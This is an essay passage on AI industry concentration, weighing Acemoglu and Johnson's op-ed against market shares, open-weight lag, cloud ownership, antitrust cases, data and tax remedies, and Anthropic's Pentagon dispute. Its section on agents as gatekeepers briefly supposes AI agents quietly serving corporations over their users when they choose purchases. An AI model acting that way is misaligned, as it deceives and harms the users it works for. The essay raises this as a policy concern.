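Acemoglu and Johnson wrote in 2023 that Microsoft and Alphabet had "seized a large lead". Three years later, Alphabet is one of several leaders, and Microsoft's own models are not among the best. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and ahead of the top models from OpenAI and Google with 53 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The OECD also finds that rivals have repeatedly contested the lead in model capabilities while prices have fallen.

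Anthropic, a start-up founded in 2021, is a counterexample to the op-ed's account of costs, which implies that such a firm could not compete. OpenAI is a less clear counterexample, because one could count it as part of Microsoft, as many people did in 2023.

The free, open-weight models have done better still. In June 2023 Meta was about to release Llama 2, which SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI analysis firm, calls the first open model to approach the frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap since then by taking an open-weight model's score and counting back to the day when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

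But the gap has not steadily closed. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. Open models have kept pace with a fast-moving frontier but have not caught up. Raschka points out that the labs may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

For most customers, a lag of three months probably matters less than the price. Moonshot charged $2 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $10 per million of output, half what Anthropic charged for Opus 5.5. A company unhappy with its supplier can therefore credibly threaten to leave. Acemoglu described this sort of openness to the Senate as the better of two paths.

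Running an open-weight model still takes a lot of computing capacity, however. Krywko (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled the earlier Kimi K3 in July 2026, because it had run out of capacity. Publishing the weights let other organisations host the model, but many of the machines they use belong to the big cloud companies, which earn money from hosting a model whether or not they made it. Amazon, the largest cloud company, also makes the best American open-weight model.

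### Who supplies the labs and who controls them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud specialist CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI. Google is also one of Anthropic's closest competitors.

The cloud companies that supply AI labs with computing also own stakes in them. Microsoft said it owned roughly 27% of OpenAI after the lab restructured in October 2025. Amazon had by then invested $8 billion in Anthropic. Google owned 14% of Anthropic, with no votes and no board seat, according to court filings reported by The New York Times in March 2025. Later funding rounds have probably changed these percentages. Labs spend much of the capital they raise from cloud companies on computing, so part of the money returns to the investors. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns against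 corporate concentration in AI, argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are therefore best placed to win whichever model succeeds. They can absorb losses on particular products for years while demand for computing grows.

The companies' results fit that argument. Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, have grown much richer despite losing their exclusive lead in models. Google's cloud revenue reached $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 103% in a year, and Microsoft's Azure grew by 48% to $33.2 billion, Haranas reported. By September 2025, Microsoft's market value had reached $4 trillion and Alphabet's had passed $3 trillion, up from the $2.4 trillion and $1.6 trillion that Acemoglu and Johnson gave in 2023.

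Cloud companies and AI labs depend on each other, which limits the power that cloud companies have over the labs. A cloud company that cut off OpenAI or Anthropic would lose one of its largest customers to a rival, and the number of rivals is growing. SpaceX now rents computing capacity to Anthropic, and even to Google. A lab with several suppliers can bargain with each of them, unless they are all short of chips at the same time.

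Owning shares has not brought control either. Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026 gives outside shareholders almost no say, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing the vote. Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

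This arrangement protects Anthropic from Amazon and Google, which is a point against the op-ed. It also leaves an important technology in the hands of seven people and a few trustees, which is close to what Acemoglu and Johnson mean by a vision oligarchy. Other labs are fairly similar. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes, Larry Page and Sergey Brin control Alphabet the same way, and Musk controls SpaceX. OpenAI is the exception, since a non-profit foundation appoints its board under its 2025 restructuring. More firms now compete at the frontier than in 2023, but a small group of people still has the final say over them.

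### Assistants as a source of information

Acemoglu and Johnson feared that chatbots would give people one confident answer without accessible sources, and so give the companies that make them the kind of control over knowledge that scribes and broadcasters once had. This is why concentration among assistants matters to their argument, and it has little to do with prices.

OpenAI serves around one billion people, up from the 100 million weekly ChatGPT users it announced in November 2023. Alphabet said in October 2025 that its Gemini app had more than 650 million monthly users. These counts suggest that two companies reach most of the audience, and that the larger share of it uses OpenAI, which started without a search engine, browser or phone. The counts can't be converted into market shares, because many people use more than one assistant and companies define a user differently.

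The complaint about sources is out of date as a description of the products, because ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all search the web and link to what they find. But most readers don't open the links, so for them an answer with sources works much like one without. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of about 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page showed an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on about 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

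Many people also ask these tools about politics. The AP-NORC poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 21% of US adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterm elections. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reported a test of seven chatbots in which 14% of October's answers on how to vote were wrong or outdated. The error rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The non-profit that commissioned the test, however, got comparable results on the web version.

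These errors look like carelessness rather than manipulation, and they differed too much between products to be a single official line. What Acemoglu and Johnson fear would require a company that shapes answers to suit itself and users who can't tell. A developer has the means to do this, since one update can change what a model tells a billion people. But a voter who doubts ChatGPT can ask Claude the same question in a minute, whereas a medieval peasant could not check with a second priest that quickly.

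### Agents as gatekeepers

That easy comparison may become rarer as assistants turn into agents, which act for the user by booking the flight, choosing the insurer or buying the groceries. Someone who reads ten search results can notice that the first three are advertisements, but someone whose agent buys a kettle never sees the ones it rejected. The Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, warns in *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026) that agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies. In the institute's earlier *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, Sally Hubbard argues that policymakers must ensure either that agents serve their users or that users know when an agent is working for a corporation.

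An article from Brookings points out that AI model providers also sell products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code for programmers, that compete with the products their customers build on the models. The providers can decide how those customers use the models, or cut off their access.

The best reply is that AI agents may weaken the existing gatekeepers before creating new ones. KGI's *Agentic Information Future*, a research programme at Georgetown University, says agents could seriously disrupt or even replace search engines and social media as the internet's gatekeepers. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a white paper from a think tank generally sceptical of antitrust intervention, argues that European rules written around today's large platforms could soon be outdated because AI may change competition in those markets, though it grants that worries about the incumbents remain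 important.

OpenAI's growth supports the sceptics by showing that a company can reach a billion people without owning an existing platform. But an agent will be harder to leave than a chatbot once it holds its user's passwords, payment details and years of preferences. The Open Markets Institute's forecast therefore depends a good deal on whether people can take that data with them when they switch, and whether Apple, Google and Microsoft let rival agents work properly on their devices.

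### What a bust would do

All these market shares were measured during a boom. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like those of the American railways could concentrate the industry further by letting dominant firms absorb their rivals, unless regulators act first.

The railway history supports him. Construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, and spending peaked at almost 5% of GDP in the early 1870s, according to Fortune (2026). The industry consolidated after the Panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

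AI companies are similarly divided between those that could survive a crash and those that might not. Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon have paid for much of their construction out of profits, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on selling shares and on investors such as Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds. If outside funding stopped, the labs would still owe rent on their computers, and the companies they rent from would be the obvious buyers of the labs. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, already expects many of the new cloud companies to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

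An AI bust could turn out differently for two reasons. First, the large firms are more exposed than their profits suggest, because some of their recent growth comes from sales to the labs, and a failed lab stops paying. Second, anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro keeps it even if Moonshot fails, whereas a bankrupt railway's track went to whoever bought the company. Princeton CITP suggests that open-weight research could outlive a bust and feed later innovation, if regulation supports it. Users would still need chips to run the models, and five companies own most of those chips, although they would presumably rent them out cheaply after a crash.

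## What has become of the proposed remedies

By December 2026 Congress had enacted none of the op-ed's four remedies. Courts, state governments, unions and European regulators have provided partial substitutes, but these often benefit people other than those Acemoglu and Johnson had in mind.

### Ownership rights over data

Acemoglu and Johnson wanted individuals to own the data behind AI systems. In return for the data, they wanted companies to "address problems that communities define" and make workers more productive. They did not envisage monthly payments to individuals. Acemoglu also argued to the Senate that property rights would give companies an incentive to invest in better data, which they have little reason to do when they can take data for free.

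It is hard to say who would be paid for their data, or how much. If OpenAI set aside $10 billion a year (an invented figure) for its roughly one billion users, each would get $10. No user could hold out for more, because a model loses almost nothing without one person's posts. *Too Much Data* (2022), which Acemoglu wrote with three colleagues, showed that one person's data reveals a good deal about other people, which lowers the price of everyone's data. Data ownership would therefore need some form of collective bargaining, like a trade union.

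American courts have meanwhile been deciding the narrower question of whether training a model on someone's work infringes copyright. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought and scanned, but could not keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. In the same week as Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, though he thought authors with better evidence of harm to their sales would often win.

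The settlement paid for piracy, not for training. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that buys one copy of a book owes its author nothing more for training on it. People who wrote forum posts or product reviews got nothing, and employees usually have no claim either, because their employer owns the copyright in what they produce at work. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) worry about employees in particular. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, they describe companies that train a model on their own experts' work and then no longer need the experts, which they call "expertise theft".

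Facebook users have asked an appeals court to revive an antitrust suit alleging that Meta's monopoly let it take their personal data without compensation, according to MediaPost's *Meta Users Press Appeals Court To Reinstate Monopoly Claims* (2026).

Paying for data could also entrench the leading companies. Anthropic could afford a $1.5 billion bill that would have finished most start-ups.

### Limits on surveillance

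An employer who can't see what workers are doing has to give them a reason to work well, such as good pay or fair treatment. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that constant monitoring lets the employer enforce compliance and keep more of the profit. Their example is Teleperformance, a call-centre contractor that began using AI to analyse video from the homes of its workers in Colombia. The system marked people as idle if they stopped typing for too long, and sent managers screenshots of workers who ate at their desks.

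The main objection to limiting workplace monitoring is that some of it is useful, for instance to prevent accidents or theft, as Acemoglu and his co-authors accept. A law has to distinguish useful monitoring from coercive monitoring, and the same camera may do both. In 2023 Acemoglu suggested that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency for workplace safety, make this distinction. The 2026 paper still proposes updating health and safety rules to limit intrusive monitoring, which indicates that little had happened in between.

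California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer workers' emotions since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's broader rules on AI in hiring and management were due in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

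A workplace law would do nothing about surveillance by governments. In *Will Democracies Stand Up to Big Brother?*, Johnson, Acemoglu and Barmack call for international standards on AI surveillance. They expect authoritarian governments to refuse, and want democracies to prepare to use economic pressure.

### A graduated corporate tax

The op-ed gives no rates for its graduated tax, but suppose, for illustration, that the rate is 20% on a company's first $10 billion of profit and 40% on everything above that. A company earning $100 billion, about what Alphabet earned in 2024, would pay $2 billion on the first $10 billion and $36 billion on the rest, or $38 billion in all. Ten companies earning $10 billion each would pay a total of $20 billion.

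A break-up also raises costs, because the separate companies lose economies of scale. The last column shows how far total pre-tax profit could fall before shareholders were worse off than if the company had stayed whole.

| Equal companies | Total tax | Tax saved | Fall in profit that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $38 billion | – | – |
| 2 | $36 billion | $2 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 5 | $30 billion | $8 billion | $13.3 billion |
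| 10 | $20 billion | $18 billion | $22.5 billion |

At these rates, splitting a company in two would barely save enough to cover the legal fees. Splitting it into ten would pay unless doing so reduced total profit by more than about a fifth, which it might if each piece had to train its own leading AI model. Shareholders would probably prefer to divide the company by product, so that only one successor had to train one. That would leave the AI business about as dominant in its own market as before.

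A high top rate also gives companies more reason to move profits abroad. A dollar shifted to a country with a 15% rate saves 5 cents if the home rate is 20% and 25 cents if it is 40%. The tax is also based on profit rather than power. An AI lab that spent all its revenue on computing would pay almost nothing, even with a billion users, while a supermarket chain with thin margins and enormous sales could fall in the top bracket. If a large company did not split up, the government would at least collect the full $38 billion, which Acemoglu and Johnson would spend on public goods, particularly education.

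The United States has taxed corporate profits at a flat 21% since 2018. The closest thing to a graduated tax is a 15% minimum that applies only to companies with profits above $1 billion. Acemoglu told the Senate that firms and workers together paid 25–30% in tax on labour, compared with about 5% on equipment and computers. Congress's 2025 tax law widened the gap by permanently allowing companies to deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately.

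Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) proposed another tax in *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* and compared it to "sin taxes" on unhealthy goods. Maryland had already passed a digital advertising tax in 2021, at rates that rise from 2.5% to 10% with a company's worldwide revenue, and technology companies have fought it in court. Canada abandoned a broader digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

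### Steering AI towards machine usefulness

The February 2026 paper is the fullest account so far of what "machine usefulness" would require. It distinguishes five kinds of technological change and finds only one, the creation of new tasks, to be unambiguously good for workers. Technology that lets less skilled people do a job helps the newcomers but can lower the pay of everyone who does that job. As ride-hailing made it easier to become a driver, the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, while their average earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the national average.

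The authors illustrate the choice with two imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance, both of which would keep planes flying. One would guide an untrained person through each step, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" could do the work. The other would make a technician's training more valuable by helping them diagnose faults, choose tests and learn from rare cases.

Managers may choose the first tool even if it is less productive. Suppose a firm produces $100 of value, of which skilled workers get $40 because they are hard to replace. A tool that makes them replaceable cuts output to $90 and their pay to $20. The shareholders' part rises from $60 to $70, although the firm now produces less. (These are invented figures, but Acemoglu and Restrepo have found that companies do aim automation at tasks that pay unusually well.)

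Government purchasing is the most practical of the paper's nine policy directions. Public insurance pays for $2.1 trillion of America's $4.9 trillion in health spending, and governments fund 92% of school spending. Governments could ask for tools that help nurses and teachers do more. Electronic health records are a precedent. They spread from about 10% of hospitals to nearly all of them in less than a decade after Congress introduced incentives and penalties in 2009. By comparison, federal spending on AI research was close to $3 billion a year from 2022 to 2024, a small fraction of what OpenAI alone has committed to computing in 2026.

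Other proposals include equal taxation of labour and equipment, legal protection for workers' expertise, and a formal say for workers in how companies use AI. Another is stricter antitrust enforcement, because start-ups tend to build whatever the dominant companies will buy. The last is to loosen occupational licensing so that nurse practitioners, for instance, could use AI to do some of doctors' work. The American Medical Association has resisted such changes to licensing for decades. Organised workers can block technology that would help other workers, a problem the op-ed doesn't address when it praises countervailing power.

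Smith's doubt about whether anyone can tell which tools will help workers would still apply to public buyers. The US patent office has given its examiners AI search features, and almost 80% of them had used one by June 2024. Even so, Acemoglu and his co-authors call the tool pro-worker only tentatively, because it might just save labour.

The nine directions do not include the graduated tax, and Acemoglu's approach has become less legislative in other ways. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, he rejected a regulator that would permit only pro-worker AI. He said change had to begin with the aspirations of technology companies, with public policy in "a supporting role". This answers the charge of central planning, but it relies heavily on the goodwill of people whose vision he distrusts.

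### Democratic control

Acemoglu's 2026 writing puts more weight on who makes decisions about AI. His exchange with Gans covered competition between labs and three other arguments for leaving AI to experts: politics is too polarised, the subject is too complicated for most citizens, and the labs' leaders are ethical enough to trust. On polarisation, he replied that a big decision can sometimes bring a society together. In Lichtenberg's *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (2026), he gave the examples of American state referendums on gay marriage and the grassroots movements on abortion in Ireland, during which many people changed their minds.

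Those votes asked yes-or-no questions that any adult could understand, unlike "Should AI create new tasks?" Acemoglu has not yet said which institution would turn a public preference into instructions for engineers. Citizens could more easily vote on particular uses, such as whether an employer may dismiss someone based on software output.

Senator Bernie Sanders has announced that he is working on a more drastic plan, which would put half of each of the largest AI companies into public ownership. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) objects that elites could still control a publicly owned company. Public ownership also poses a fiscal danger, because a government that owned half of OpenAI would profit when OpenAI's customers replaced their staff, and so might be less inclined to protect those workers.

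### The antitrust cases

Acemoglu and Johnson joked that the American government could no longer regulate "anything larger than a kitten". Since then, the government has proved in court that Google broke the law in two markets, but it has not persuaded a judge to break up the company.

In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had protected its monopoly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) recounts that a year after the ruling, Mehta declined to ban the payments, partly because he thought AI competitors threatened Google's position. (Vaheesan's employer, the Open Markets Institute, backed the government.) The success of newcomers such as OpenAI thus helped Google keep its deals, although Mehta forbade exclusive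 ones, including any for its Gemini assistant.

Both sides have appealed. The states that sued argue that Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google replies that it won on merit. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that the parties asked the court to hear the appeals as soon as 9 December 2026. That is more than six years after the government filed the case, which began before ChatGPT existed.

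The second case concerned software for selling advertising space on websites. Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had coerced publishers into using its tool by tying it to its advertising exchange, but in September 2026 she refused to make Google sell either one. Instead, Google must connect both to Prebid, an open-source alternative, send real-time bids to competing tools, share data and stop favouring itself in bidding. The Department of Justice (2026) called this "substantial relief". These measures may well help publishers, but they don't reduce Google's size and wealth, which were the op-ed's concern.

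The Federal Trade Commission lost its case against Meta in November 2025 and has appealed. According to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026), Meta argues that it is no longer mainly a network of friends, whose posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's. Facebook had changed its algorithm to favour such posts only eight years earlier, and the market changed faster than the lawsuit could proceed. Federal enforcers are now "0-3" in attempts to break up big technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, and trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

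European regulators have acted more directly on AI. In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Google was using publishers' work in its AI answers on unfair terms, and whether Meta was shutting rival chatbots out of WhatsApp. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed in January 2026 that publishers should be able to keep their work out of Google's AI summaries. But it had decided in 2025 not to investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because it did not think Microsoft controlled the lab. These interventions may stop old monopolies from spreading into AI, but they do little about the ownership of chips and data centres.

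### Voluntary promises and political money

The White House has relied on agreements with the companies, which signed a voluntary accord with Trump on 29 September 2026. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, after the companies have chosen their auditors. The commitments concern safety, and even full compliance would not change who owns the companies or who receives their profits.

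Trump also does not want the accord to become strict law. He told foreign leaders, "We oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

The companies are spending heavily to influence the next set of rules. Leading the Future, a political committee whose main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports candidates who want safeguards. This division in the industry gives legislators some freedom to act, but both sides' money comes from AI companies and their investors. Fortune (2026) reported that Acemoglu now counts "regulatory capture" among the characteristics of the biggest AI companies.

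The technology industry's money has not always won it the laws it wants. Large technology companies supported a proposed ban on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. The op-ed's description of Congress would not have led anyone to expect that defeat. California and New York then passed safety laws for the most advanced models.

### Unions and local voters

Some unions have won limits on AI through their contracts. After a five-month strike in 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters won a rule that studios cannot require them to use AI. Actors won the right to consent to digital copies of themselves and be paid for them. In December 2023 Microsoft, one of the two companies the op-ed criticizes, agreed that its video-game subsidiary ZeniMax would notify the workers' union and bargain with it when AI might affect members' work.

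These agreements mostly govern how employers use AI, not what AI companies build. They also cover few people, since only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union. The screenwriters could stop production across an industry, but call-centre staff, whose work AI can do more easily, have much less leverage.

Voters have been more effective at stopping the construction of data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers* (November 2026) that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

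This is a form of countervailing power that Acemoglu and Johnson did not foresee, and companies could not dismiss it as mere academic opinion. But opponents mostly cited electricity bills, water and pollution, and a company can answer those complaints by building somewhere else. If suitable sites become scarce, the companies that already own data centres will gain an advantage over newcomers.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

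Acemoglu and Johnson want a government strong enough to stand up to AI companies. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how such a government might use its strength. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

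The courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

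Anthropic, a private company, was asking for a limit on surveillance that Acemoglu and Johnson expected to come from Congress, and the executive branch was resisting it. One can reasonably object that elected governments, not company founders, should decide how an army fights, but that argument is weaker for surveillance of the government's own citizens, who need protection from the officials who would order it. The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, and the same could be said of any lab that keeps control of its models after selling access to them.

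The op-ed wants more competition between labs, but competition makes a refusal like Anthropic's less effective, because the Pentagon can buy from a lab that sets no conditions. A law against mass surveillance would bind the government whichever lab it bought from.
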